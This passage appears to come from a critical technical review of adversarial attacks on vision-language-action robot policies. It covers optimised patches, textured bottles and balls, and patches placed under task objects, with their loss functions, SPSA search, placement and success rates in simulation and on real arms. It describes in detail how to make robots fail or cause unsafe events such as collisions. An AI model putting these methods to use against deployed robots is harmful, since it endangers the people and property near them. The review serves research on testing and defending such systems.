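| Attack | $K$ | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and curvature | 10 | 33.4 | 83.2 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 58.7 |
| Attention and curvature | 20 | 70.4 | 86.4 | 60.2 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
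| Attention and curvature | 30 | 73.8 | 90.7 | 72.8 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| Attention and curvature | 40 | 72.4 | 89.7 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 80.7 |
| UADA | 10 | 21.1 | 32.6 | 28.6 | 12.0 | 23.6 |
| UADA | 20 | 53.6 | 35.9 | 32.4 | 47.5 | 42.4 |
| UADA | 30 | 57.4 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| UADA | 40 | 46.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 56.5 |
| UPA | 10 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 29.6 | 37.3 | 34.1 |
| UPA | 20 | 49.3 | 41.8 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
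| UPA | 30 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| UPA | 40 | 48.0 | 57.9 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 55.1 |

The new attack caused the most failures in every setting except Spatial at $K=10$, where UPA caused slightly more. Its normalised attack success rate, which counts delays as well as failures, was the highest in every setting.

More frames helped up to $K=30$ and made little difference after that. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues attribute the small falls at $K=40$ on the three shorter suites to the patch having less time to act. This is plausible, because a policy that has worked undisturbed for 40 steps may already have done much of a short task. But the falls are between 1.0 and 1.4 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 rollouts.

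They also suggest that Spatial tasks are harder to disrupt because the movements are short and tightly constrained, so the policy can correct small deviations. At $K=30$, however, the failure rate on Goal was one percentage point lower than on Spatial. Wang and colleagues found Spatial one of the easier suites to disrupt, with nearly every rollout failing under most of their patches.

### The short optimisation of UADA and UPA

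At $K=30$, the new attack caused an average failure rate 22 points higher than UADA did and 25 points higher than UPA did. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues gave all the attacks the same prefix and the same 50 iterations to keep the comparison even. As designed, UADA and UPA make 100,000 updates, in 2,000 iterations of 50 inner steps. In this comparison they made 2,500 updates (one fortieth as many) if they kept the inner steps, or 50 (one two-thousandth) if each iteration was a single update.

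The step size could matter even more. With the original attacks' step size of 0.002, 50 updates would change a pixel by only about a tenth of the brightness range, so the patch would still look much like its random starting colours. The new attack uses a different optimiser with an initial step size of 20, and the team doesn't say whether it changed the baselines' settings to match.

Some of the results look like those of barely optimised patches. At $K=20$, the average failure rates were 42.4 per cent for UADA and 42.8 per cent for both UPA and the targeted attack TMA, although their losses are quite different. In the illustrated rollouts, the arm usually recovered from UPA after a brief deviation, whereas Wang and colleagues saw UPA push the gripper out of the camera's view with the full optimisation.

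The baselines' average failure rates rose as $K$ went from 10 to 30, even though a longer prefix leaves fewer frames with the patch in view. Better optimisation from more frames could explain the rise. It could also be that the team placed all the patches by attention, and that by frame 30 the attended area contained the gripper or the object it was about to grasp. The team describes the baselines without giving their placement or size.

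With full optimisation, UADA made 99.8 to 100 per cent of rollouts fail and UPA 89.7 per cent, both above the new attack's best average of 81.0 per cent. In *ExecGap*, a later paper by a team with two of the same members, UADA patches optimised on 100 recorded demonstrations per suite made OpenVLA fail every rollout on Spatial, Object and Goal. The short-prefix comparison is therefore evidence that the new losses work better with few frames and few iterations, but not that the new attack is stronger when the attacker has more of either.

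The comparison of generation times is also incomplete. UADA-style optimisation over complete rollouts took between 351 and 783 seconds per patch, about 7 to 17 times as long as the new attack. But the team reports no failure rates for these full-rollout patches, so readers can't tell whether the longer optimisation made them more effective. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a much longer time, 15 hours, for one UADA patch on the same type of processor.

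### Failures that would have happened anyway

The reported failure rates include rollouts that would have failed without a patch. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues do not report OpenVLA's failure rates on LIBERO without a patch, and the rates other teams report differ widely. The table compares two sets of these unpatched rates with the results at $K=30$.

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
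| No patch, Wang and colleagues | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% |
| No patch, *ExecGap* | 13.6% | 23.6% | 49.8% | 59.2% |
| UPA, $K=30$ | 53.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 57.2% |
| UADA, $K=30$ | 57.4% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 54.7% |
| Attention and curvature, $K=30$ | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |

If the unpatched rates in *ExecGap* applied here, neither UADA nor UPA would have had any effect on the Long suite, and UPA would have had almost none on Goal. The new attack would have raised the failure rate on Long by 27 points, or by 40 points using Wang and colleagues' unpatched rate.

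Neither set of unpatched failure rates can exactly match this experiment, because UADA's failure rate on Long at $K=10$ was only 12.0 per cent. If the team used a more reliable OpenVLA model or left out rollouts that fail without a patch, the new attack would have caused most of the failures. The Spatial and Object results are less sensitive to this uncertainty, because the new attack's failure rates on those suites exceed both unpatched rates by at least 58 percentage points.

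### Results on Hume

The tests on a second policy, Hume (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025), largely avoid this problem. Hume has two parts. The slower part, a vision-language model, uses flow matching to produce several candidate action sequences four times a second, estimates how useful each would be, and passes on the best one. The faster part, a small network with its own image encoder, refines short pieces of that sequence up to 90 times a second using the latest camera image.

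Under Xiaofei Wang and colleagues' attack, Hume failed in 82.2 to 86.3 per cent of rollouts across the four LIBERO suites at $K=30$, and in 52.2 to 69.0 per cent at $K=10$. Its average success rate on LIBERO without a patch is 98.6 per cent, so ordinary failures can account for very few of these.

Choosing the best of several candidates evidently didn't protect the policy. One likely reason is that the same vision-language model produces both the candidates and their value estimates, so a patch that distorts one can distort the other. The fast part also receives the patched image, so it can't provide an independent check.

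The experiment doesn't include UADA, UPA or a random patch. The team also doesn't explain how it computed the gradient of the curvature loss through Hume's repeated denoising steps, which caused problems for earlier attacks on flow-matching policies.

### Removing one loss at a time

The team tested both policies against versions of the attack that used only one of the two losses. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites.

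| Version | OpenVLA, $K=10$ | OpenVLA, $K=30$ | Hume, $K=10$ | Hume, $K=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 58.7% | 81.0% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Without the attention loss | 47.4% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 74.4% |
| Without the curvature loss | 46.9% | 67.0% | 48.9% | 73.7% |

Removing either loss lowered the average by 9 to 17 points, so both seem to help. On OpenVLA at $K=30$, each reduced version still caused more failures on average than UADA or UPA. Both reduced versions keep the attention-based placement, which may explain some of that lead. The team didn't test a patch made with neither loss (random colours at the attended position), which would have shown how much of the lead comes from placement.

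The number of candidate directions had a surprisingly large effect. With 100 directions, the average failure rate at $K=30$ was 80.1 per cent, and adding more barely raised it. With the fewest directions the team tried, it was 44.6 per cent, well below the 67.0 per cent without any curvature loss. The choice of direction alone doesn't easily explain this, because even 50 random directions would typically include one within about 13 degrees of a reversal, compared with 10 degrees for 100. The patches may instead vary greatly in strength from one optimisation run to another, but the team doesn't report repeated runs.

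The curvature estimate was fairly stable, although curvature increased in only 70.8 per cent of cases with 10 frames, compared with 90.7 per cent with 20 and 81.7 per cent with 30. A short recording may already contain a bend sharper than any the attacker can add, for example if the arm hardly moved at first. This could be one reason the results were weaker with 10 frames.

### The test on a ROKAE arm

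For the real-world test, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm with a two-finger gripper and an overhead camera. They printed a patch 18 cm square and mounted it on a rigid support in the workspace, roughly facing the camera. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
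| Put a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from a red bowl to a grey bowl | 58% | 8% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. The patch eliminated 83 per cent of the successes on the first task and 86 per cent on the second. In Wang and colleagues' test on a UR10e arm, 43 per cent of tasks that the robot could normally do failed under a UADA patch. The new method's stronger result is a little surprising, because the published version doesn't randomly vary angle or lighting during optimisation. Keeping the patch nearly face-on to the camera may have made this variation less necessary. The two tests used different robots, cameras and patches, so they can't show which attack works better in the real world.

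The team tested neither a random printed patch nor a blank board of the same size, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from the optimised pattern. It could be a small share, since in Chen and colleagues' simulations a random patterned square on the table, with no optimisation, reduced one diffusion policy's success from 86 to 12 per cent. The 18 cm board may also have hidden part of the scene or blocked the arm, and the team doesn't say where the board stood in relation to the objects.

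*ExecGap* leaves the same question open because it compares its patches with random ones in simulation but not on the real robots. Its real-world tests include another ROKAE arm of the same model, again with 50 clean and 50 attacked trials for each combination of robot and policy.

The test also gives little evidence about partial observation in practice. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues use a prefix of 40 frames unless they state otherwise, presumably for the printed patch too, but they don't say whether one patch served both tasks. They had to print and mount the patch before the trials, so it was probably in view from the first frame. In the simulated tests, the policy had 10 to 40 clean frames before the patch appeared.

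## Patterned objects and gradient-free optimisation

A wrist-mounted camera moves with every action, so a flat patch on the table appears to change shape and size between frames and sometimes drops out of view. At an angle φ from face-on, the patch's apparent area is about cos φ of its face-on area, which is half at 60 degrees and 17 per cent at 80. The patch also covers about ten times as much of the image from 25 cm away as from 80 cm. A three-dimensional object avoids part of this problem. A ball, for example, looks equally large from every side, but the camera sees less than half of its surface at once, so every side needs an effective pattern.

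### Gradients through a renderer

Lee and colleagues attacked a small policy that receives only the wrist-camera image and no instruction. The policy had learned in simulation, by trial and error, to reach for a can of tomato soup. They placed a mustard bottle in the scene and optimised the colours on its surface.

To do this, they needed to know how each point of the bottle's texture affects the robot's action. The usual robot simulators don't provide gradients through the renderer, the program that draws the scene. The team therefore drew the bottle separately for every camera position with a differentiable renderer, and pasted it into the simulator's image as they would a flat patch. If a pixel takes 70 per cent of its colour from one point of the texture and 30 per cent from the next, the renderer splits the pixel's gradient between them in the same proportions, adjusted for lighting.

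The images come from ten-step rollouts with the current texture, so the optimisation uses views that a misled robot reaches, unlike optimisation on recorded demonstrations. The gradient still treats each camera position as fixed, so it doesn't account for how one wrong action changes the later views.

The attack is targeted. Its main loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pose}}=1-\cos(\mathbf v_{\text{ee}},\mathbf v_{\text{target}})+0.1\,\|\mathbf p_{\text{adv}}-\mathbf p_{\text{next}}\|,$$

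where $\mathbf v_{\text{ee}}$ is the gripper's heading after the action, $\mathbf v_{\text{target}}$ the direction to the bottle, and $\mathbf p_{\text{next}}$ and $\mathbf p_{\text{adv}}$ the positions of the gripper and the bottle. Minimising it points the gripper at the bottle and brings it closer. A second loss with a weight of 0.01 shifts the policy's visual focus from the can to the bottle. The optimisation starts with distant views, which show only coarse features, and moves on to close ones. In this order the attack made 81.8 per cent of rollouts fail, compared with 75.4 per cent when it mixed all distances from the start.

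An untargeted version, which maximised the squared difference between the actions with and without the attack, caused only 15.2 per cent of rollouts to fail. Lee and colleagues explain that nothing kept the bottle in view, so the policy recovered once the bottle had left the image. The targeted attack draws the gripper towards the bottle, which keeps the camera pointed at it. This explanation may be incomplete. Even from starting distances of 25 to 36 cm, the untargeted texture changed the movement by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.53 for the targeted one, so the optimisation may also have gone badly. An untargeted attack can work through a wrist camera if the pattern can't leave the image, as Tae and Lee found when they pasted a patch over π0's gripper.

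### Flat patches compared with objects

For a fair comparison, Lee and colleagues optimised the top of a thin slab with the same renderer and losses. The table gives the share of rollouts that failed and the share in which the gripper went to the attacker's object.

| Viewing angle | Slab: failed | Slab: drawn to it | Bottle: failed | Bottle: drawn to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 77.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 78.0% |
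| 30–40° | 65.0% | 46.4% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| 50–60° | 51.8% | 27.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| 70–90° | 44.2% | 10.6% | 56.6% | 34.2% |
| Average of all angles | 60.6% | 39.9% | 69.2% | 57.9% |

At steep angles, the slab lost most of its power to steer the robot but still made many rollouts fail. The bottle also became less effective. Its average advantage over the slab was 18 percentage points for steering and 9 for failure, so viewpoint matters less to an attacker who only wants the task to fail.

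The team tested a patterned cube and a patterned cylinder on a real Fetch robot with a wrist camera, running 30 trials of each object in each of two settings. Failure rates ranged from 60 to 77 per cent, compared with 81 to 85 per cent in simulation. The real-world rates have a margin of error of 15 to 18 percentage points. The real-world test included neither a flat patch nor a plain cube or cylinder, so it can't show how much the shape or the pattern contributed.

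*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared textures with flat patches on a real robot. It optimised the surface of the objects the robot had to handle, using an untargeted loss that maximises the difference between the robot's actions with and without the texture. The robot needs to look at these objects to do its task, so the pattern tends to stay in view even without a targeted loss. On a real Franka arm, the textures produced failure rates of about 67 per cent in the positions tested, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for flat patches and 50 to 57 per cent for flat patches optimised with random transformations. In simulation, a change of camera angle reduced the flat patch's failure rate from 100 to 67.4 per cent, while the failure rate for textures stayed above 80 per cent under every change tested. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of shape, because the texture also covers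 the object the robot has to find.

### A pattern wrapped around a ball

Yang and colleagues attacked π0 and RDT, two much larger policies, using a patterned ball with a 3 cm radius. Both policies controlled a two-armed robot with one overhead camera and a camera on each wrist.

The pattern is a square of 128 by 128 pixels. The team doesn't give the formula for wrapping it around the ball, but the usual one turns column $u$ into a longitude and row $v$ into a latitude:

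$$\lambda=\frac{2\pi u}{128},\qquad \varphi=\pi\left(\frac{v}{128}-\frac12\right),\qquad \mathbf q=r\,(\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi).$$

At the equator, each pixel would be about 1.5 mm wide and 0.7 mm high, narrowing towards the poles. During the search, the team shifts all the columns sideways together by random amounts, which has the same effect as turning the ball about its vertical axis. The team also rotates the flat square by random angles, but most of these rotations don't correspond to any turn of the ball. The search may therefore not have optimised the pattern for a ball that has rolled onto its side.

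### Estimating a gradient from two trials

Yang and colleagues treat the policies' gradients as inaccessible. This was a choice for π0, because Tae and Lee computed gradients through it, as did *Tex3D*. The experiment is still useful because it tests what an attacker could achieve without gradients.

The search method is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It raises or lowers each of the pattern's 49,152 colour values by a small amount $c$, with a random sign for each, and then does the opposite. If $\mathbf P$ is the pattern and $\boldsymbol\Delta$ the list of random signs, the estimated gradient is

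$$\hat{\mathbf g}=\frac{\mathcal L(\mathbf P+c\boldsymbol\Delta)-\mathcal L(\mathbf P-c\boldsymbol\Delta)}{2c}\,\boldsymbol\Delta .$$

In effect, SPSA tries two slightly different balls and moves every colour towards the one with the lower loss. For a smooth loss and small $c$, the gradient estimates are right on average, but each is very noisy. The typical cosine similarity between an estimate and the true gradient is $1/\sqrt{49{,}152}$, or about 0.005. Averaging 500 independent estimates would raise this to only about 0.1.

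The policies' random starting noise makes this worse. Two rollouts with the same ball can end differently, so a measured difference between two almost identical balls can be due to chance.

The team ran 500 iterations for each of 26 combinations of policy and task. With two trial patterns per iteration, that makes 26,000 evaluations, or 39,000 if each iteration also repeated the run without the ball, as in the published algorithm. The search took about a week on an A100 GPU. If that week covered all 26 combinations, each evaluation took 15 to 23 seconds and was probably a single rollout.

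Lee and colleagues' optimisation took about 5 hours on a consumer graphics card, but their policy was far smaller. They needed the policy's weights, a 3D model of the object and a differentiable renderer. Yang and colleagues didn't need access to the policy's internals, but needed a simulator that could run the victim policy thousands of times and output the gripper's position and whether the task had succeeded. Running the search on a real robot would mean making two new balls for every update.

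Gradient-free search can use collected frames instead of complete rollouts. The query-based version of DURA by Han and colleagues does this, because its loss needs only the action returned for each image. The number of queries it makes is several times the number of evaluations Yang and colleagues made, but each of those evaluations required the policy to choose actions throughout a task.

### The four losses

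The sphere attack combines four losses, with weights of 0.30 for path deviation, 0.45 for task failure, 0.20 for action change and 0.05 for natural appearance.

The path loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{traj}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{\alpha t/T}\,\|\mathbf p_t-\hat{\mathbf p}_t\|,$$

where $\mathbf p_t$ and $\hat{\mathbf p}_t$ are the gripper's positions without and with the ball. The exponential factor gives later steps more weight, since that is when the robot usually needs the most precision. The task loss registers when a task that succeeded without the ball fails with it. The action-change loss favours sharp turns. The appearance loss limits the strongest colour value and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother and easier to print.

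The signs in the published losses are inconsistent. The algorithm minimises the total loss, but the path and task losses as printed grow when the attack works, so minimising them would keep the arm on course. The code presumably uses the opposite signs for these two. The task loss also includes a penalty for a ball that turns a failure into a success, but this penalty can never apply because the algorithm skips tasks that fail without the ball.

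### Single actions and whole paths

A loss on single actions can give a higher score to the less harmful of two patterns, because errors in alternating directions cancel out over the path. For example, a pattern that pushes the gripper alternately 3 mm left and 3 mm right scores higher than one that always pushes it 1 mm left, but only the second carries the arm far off course. A loss on the whole path ranks the second pattern higher, and it also includes the effect of any corrections the policy makes along the way.

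The direction of an error can matter as much as its persistence. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) optimised the texture of a plate to push π0.5's movements in a chosen direction. An upward push made 67 per cent of rollouts fail, but a downward push only 9 per cent. The paper suggests that a downward push often matches the movement the robot needs to make. The downward texture also shifted the actions only a quarter as much as the upward one, so direction doesn't fully explain the difference.

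Even a large deviation from the path doesn't guarantee failure, because a robot can often do the same task in several ways. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) therefore adds a large bonus for actual failure to a loss that compares the directions of the actions over the whole rollout. The failure bonus alone would guide a search poorly, because two similar patterns usually both succeed or both fail, and comparing them then gives no information. The path and action losses provide a graded signal.

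In Yang and colleagues' tests, removing the task loss weakened the attack most. In the easy scenes, the attack lowered RDT's success rate by 32.3 points with all four losses, but by only 18.6 without the task loss. The drop was 22.9 points without the path loss and 25.7 without the action-change loss. Removing the appearance loss made no difference.

A whole-path loss gives only one number per rollout, so it doesn't show which frame or part of the pattern caused the deviation. As a compromise, *Tex3D* keeps a loss on single actions but gives more weight to frames in which the scene changes quickly, such as those around a grasp. With this weighting, OpenVLA failed in 88.1 per cent of rollouts, compared with 82.1 per cent when all frames counted equally.

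### Results with the ball

Yang and colleagues tested the ball on 13 tasks, in easy scenes and hard ones with clutter and random lighting. The averages below are calculated from their rates for individual tasks and differ from their reported averages by up to 2.4 points.

| Policy and scenes | Success without the ball | Success with the ball |
|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% |
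| π0, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% |
| π0, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% |

The team calls the pattern universal, but it tested the ball only on the policies and tasks it had used in the search. The results don't show whether the ball would work on a new policy or task.

The ball did more harm when more cameras could see it. In easy scenes, RDT's success fell by 12.4 points when only the overhead camera saw the ball, by 17.9 when only the wrist cameras did, and by 32.3 when all three did. The wrist-camera result suggests that a round object can stay effective as the cameras' views change, but the team didn't test a flat patch for comparison.

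On a real two-armed robot, the ball reduced average success over five tasks from 43.2 to 17.6 per cent for RDT and from 60.2 to 28.4 per cent for π0. In all ten combinations of policy and task, the drop in success was between 79 and 84 per cent of the drop in simulation. These ten ratios are surprisingly similar, because chance alone would typically move each one by 13 to 25 percentage points with 100 real trials per condition, and by 4 to 8 points with 1,000. The team doesn't report the number of trials.

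### The effect of any unfamiliar object

Ordinary objects can also make a robot fail. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added 1 to 12 household objects to simulated scenes, and π0's success rate fell from 71 to 47 per cent. They kept the objects away from the target and never let them hide more than half of it. π0 touched one of the added objects in 84 per cent of the scenes, so an object can obstruct the robot as well as mislead the policy. On a real arm, π0 sometimes confused a single added object with the target. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that success rates more than halved for all tested policies with five or more distractors near the target. Most of the additional failures in cluttered scenes came from reaching for the wrong object.

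An attacker can exploit this without optimising a pattern. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed one ordinary object near the gripper's usual path and moved it closer after each unsuccessful attempt. Within ten attempts, they caused the intended unsafe event, such as a collision or the grasp of a dangerous item, in 65 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the policy. Task success also fell, in some scenarios almost to zero, because the robot went for the added object instead. The attack requires far fewer rollouts than the search for the patterned ball, but its success rates aren't comparable with task failure rates because it targets particular unsafe events.

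Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball or one with a random pattern, but their tests of single losses give a rough upper limit for the effect of the ball itself. When they optimised the pattern only for action change, success fell by 8 to 12 points across the two policies and both kinds of scene. A plain ball would presumably have done no more harm, unless this pattern made the ball less disruptive. The complete attack lowered success by 31 to 40 points, so the pattern probably accounts for at least 70 per cent of that fall. Lee and colleagues' results suggest a similar limit for their bottle, since no more than 15.2 per cent of rollouts failed when it carried a weak untargeted texture.

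Both *Tex3D* and Dai and colleagues properly control for an unfamiliar texture, but they change the look of an object already in the scene instead of adding a new one. The table gives failure rates in simulation.

| Test | Usual texture | Random noise | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tex3D*, OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| *Tex3D*, π0.5, four LIBERO suites | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |
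| Dai and colleagues, OpenVLA, bowl in the Spatial suite | 23% | 47% | 75% |
| Dai and colleagues, π0.5, bowl in the Spatial suite | 1% | 2% | 60% |

For π0.5, noise alone did little harm, so optimisation explains nearly all of the effect. For OpenVLA, noise on the bowl caused almost half of the total increase in Dai and colleagues' experiment but only about a ninth in *Tex3D*. This may be because Dai and colleagues completely replaced the bowl's texture with noise, while *Tex3D* seems to have added noise to the original texture.

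Dai and colleagues also found that three bowls with optimised textures had almost the same effect on OpenVLA. One texture was optimised on the same model and tasks, one on an OpenVLA model trained on other tasks, and one on π0.5. Success rates with them were 25, 24 and 26 per cent respectively. None reliably pushed the arm upwards as intended, so on this policy the targeted textures worked largely as untargeted attacks.

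## Patches placed beneath task objects

The Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA), introduced in *One Patch, Many Policies*, puts a flat patterned square, 25 cm wide, on the table under an object and leaves the object itself unchanged. The attacker selects which object the robot will mishandle by choosing where to put the square. The same square can be reused under other objects, whereas a texture made for a bowl fits only that bowl. The paper calls this an object-targeted attack, but at the level of actions it is as untargeted as UADA or UPA because it doesn't specify the wrong action.

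### World action models

The team optimised its patches on FastWAM, a world action model. According to the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), such models combine predicting the future scene with generating actions. Many first generate images of what should happen next and then work out the matching movements. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) also counts policies that predict the future only as an extra training task as world action models, and FastWAM belongs to this group.

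*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a video-generation model with a smaller, one-billion-parameter network called the action expert. During training, the video model learns to predict future frames while the action expert learns the demonstrated actions. In use, FastWAM skips video prediction. The video model processes the current camera images once, and the action expert uses the result to refine random noise into 32 future actions. Training without video prediction lowered average success on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, from 91.8 to 83.8 per cent.

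Two of the attacked policies are also world action models. *LaWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts image features for the end of the next action sequence and uses that prediction to choose its actions. Cosmos Policy generates actions and future states together in one denoising process.

### Projecting the patch into two cameras

The team optimised the patch on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Long suite. In each task, the patch lies under the first movable object that the instruction mentions, and it stays there after the robot lifts the object. The pattern has 50 by 50 pixels, each 5 mm wide on the table.

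The policy receives one image from the main camera and one from the wrist camera. For each recorded scene, the attack draws the patch into both:

1. Rotate the patch on the table by a random angle and vary its brightness and contrast, using the same values for both cameras.
2. Use each camera's position and lens data to calculate where the patch's four corners appear in its image.
3. Fill the four-sided shape between those corners with the patch's colours, corrected for perspective.
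4. Keep the patch only at pixels where nothing stands in front of it.

The last step compares two distances from the camera, $z_p$ to the patch and $z_s$ to whatever the original scene shows at that pixel. The patch is visible if

$$z_p\le z_s+\delta .$$

If the patch is 80 cm away and the rim of a bowl is 74 cm away at the same pixel, the rim stays in the image. Where the table is bare, the table and the patch are both 80 cm away, so the patch appears. The small tolerance $\delta$ presumably stops rounding errors from hiding the patch there.

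None of these distances depends on the patch's colours, so the gradient only has to pass through the colour lookup in step 3, and the simulator doesn't need to be differentiable. A part of the patch that both cameras see receives a gradient from both images. The scenes come from demonstrations, as in most of the earlier attacks.

In the tests, LIBERO's own renderer drew the patch as a flat object that nothing could collide with, so the arm couldn't fail by bumping into it or dragging it along.

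### A loss on the last hidden tokens

The action expert's final layer contains 32 vectors called hidden tokens, one for each future action. A final step, the readout, converts them into numbers that specify the robot's movement. OAPA runs FastWAM on the same scene with and without the patch, using the same instruction, robot state and starting noise, and maximises the difference between the two sets of tokens.

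This loss needs neither the correct action nor a chosen wrong one. One patch can therefore serve ten tasks that require different movements. The team chose the last layer because it is so close to the action. For a small change $\Delta\mathbf h$ in the tokens, the change in the actions is approximately

$$\Delta\mathbf A\approx J\,\Delta\mathbf h,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each action value to each number in the tokens. A change in the image features can fade in the many layers that follow, but a change in the final tokens only has to pass through the readout.

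*PASA-KV* provides some evidence for attacking near the model's output. It optimised a separate patch against each of 30 layers of FastWAM. How much a patch changed the visual features in its target layer correlated only loosely with the strength of the attack (0.32 and 0.53 for the two kinds of feature measured). The change in the actions predicted attack strength much better, with a rank correlation of −0.88 with task success.

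The readout can still discard a change in the tokens. Each token in FastWAM's action expert has 1,024 numbers, while an action has seven. If the readout is a linear layer applied to each token separately, at least 1,017 of the 1,024 independent directions of change have no effect on the action. OAPA's loss counts changes in those directions as much as any others. Tae and Lee's DRIFT avoids this by measuring the change in the velocity output, after the readout.

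### Relative RMS and cosine distance

The team made one patch with each of two distance measures. Let $\mathbf h$ be all the tokens without the patch, joined into one long vector, and $\mathbf h_p$ the same vector with the patch. Relative RMS (root mean square) distance is the size of the change divided by the size of the original. Cosine distance depends only on the angle $\varphi$ between the two vectors:

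$$D_R=\frac{\|\mathbf h_p-\mathbf h\|}{\|\mathbf h\|},\qquad D_C=1-\cos\varphi .$$

With a clean vector of (3, 4), which has length 5, the two measures rank some changes differently.

| Vector with the patch | Change | Relative RMS | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 16) | Four times as long, same direction | 3 | 0 |
| (4, −3) | Same length, turned by 90 degrees | 1.41 | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | Same length, reversed | 2 | 2 |
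| (−0.3, −0.4) | A tenth as long, reversed | 1.1 | 2 |

An attack using relative RMS can score well just by enlarging the vector. Cosine distance ignores length, so a tiny reversed vector scores the same as a full-sized reversed one.

### The attacks used for comparison

The team adapted four earlier attacks to FastWAM and gave them the same training scenes, patch size and placement under objects. One is UPA-RFAS, which distorts image features and attention. The other three come from work on diffusion-style policies and world action models:

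- *TAPDreamer* maximises the average change in the output of FastWAM's publicly available image encoder, using six frames from a single task.
- DRIFT is the attack by Tae and Lee on the first denoising step of flow-matching policies.
- *PASA-KV* uses short trial optimisations to find the layers where a patch most affects what the action expert reads from the image, then optimises a new patch against those layers.

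TAPDreamer and PASA-KV each reduced FastWAM's success to zero in their own papers, using patches pasted at fixed pixels. TAPDreamer's patch depends heavily on its position. When its team moved the finished patch from the upper left corner of the main image to each of the other corners, FastWAM succeeded in 93.5 to 95.0 per cent of rollouts. A patch lying on the table, seen by a moving wrist camera, is a harder test for an attack, so the higher success rates that remain under OAPA don't mean it is the weaker attack.

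### Success rates on five policies

The team ran 100 rollouts per suite for each policy and patch. Of the victim policies, only FastWAM was used in the optimisation. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | OAPA, cosine | OAPA, RMS | DRIFT | PASA-KV | UPA-RFAS | TAPDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 | 35.25 | 40.75 | 36.00 | 48.75 | 41.50 |
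| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 | 41.75 | 56.00 | 76.00 | 81.00 | 88.50 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 | 41.25 | 45.00 | 76.25 | 74.50 | 82.00 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 | 49.25 | 55.25 | 81.25 | 66.25 | 84.75 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 | 24.25 | 34.75 | 72.75 | 49.00 | 74.50 |

Both versions of OAPA reduced average success rates more than every other attack on all five policies. The difference is clear on LaWAM and π0. On FastWAM, Cosmos Policy and OpenVLA-OFT, OAPA outperformed the best earlier attack by at most 6.25 points, and with 400 rollouts per condition, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 7 points. The choice between relative RMS and cosine distance made little difference.

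Each OAPA result also comes from a single patch, and results can vary widely between optimisation runs. In a repeat test for PASA-KV, three runs attacked the same randomly chosen layers from identical starting pixels and differed mainly in the order of the training frames. FastWAM's success rates with the resulting patches were 63.5, 65.5 and 5.5 per cent. Small differences between methods are therefore hard to interpret without repeated optimisation runs.

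DRIFT also transferred much better to π0 here than in its original tests. A patch that Tae and Lee made on π0.5, visible only to the wrist camera, cut π0's success by about a quarter, while the DRIFT patch made on FastWAM cut it by nearly two thirds. Much of OAPA's effect on π0 may therefore come from the new surrogate, the placement and the patch being visible to both cameras, rather than from OAPA's loss function.

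All five policies were trained on LIBERO's tasks, objects and camera positions. The experiment therefore shows that the attack transfers between policy designs, but it doesn't test transfer to a policy trained in different surroundings. Averaged over the five policies, the effect varied greatly between suites.

| Suite | No patch | Random patch | OAPA, RMS | OAPA, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (used for optimisation) | 92.4% | 61.4% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
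| Object | 98.8% | 90.4% | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Goal | 97.0% | 87.6% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Spatial | 97.6% | 84.0% | 64.2% | 62.0% |

The Object suite was almost as vulnerable as Long, although the optimisation didn't use any Object tasks. This may be because several Long tasks, like the Object tasks, involve putting groceries into a basket. On Goal and Spatial, the policies still completed more than half of the tasks.

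### The effect of a random patch

On FastWAM, a random patch under the object lowered success by 33.25 points and the cosine patch lowered it by 63 points, so just over half of the cosine patch's effect came from having any patterned square there. The random patch accounted for a much smaller share of the drop on the other four policies, from about 11 per cent on LaWAM to 25 per cent on π0.

On the Spatial suite, optimising the patch made no clear difference to FastWAM's success rate, which was 55 per cent with the random patch, 58 with the RMS patch and 49 with the cosine patch. Each rate comes from 100 rollouts and has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

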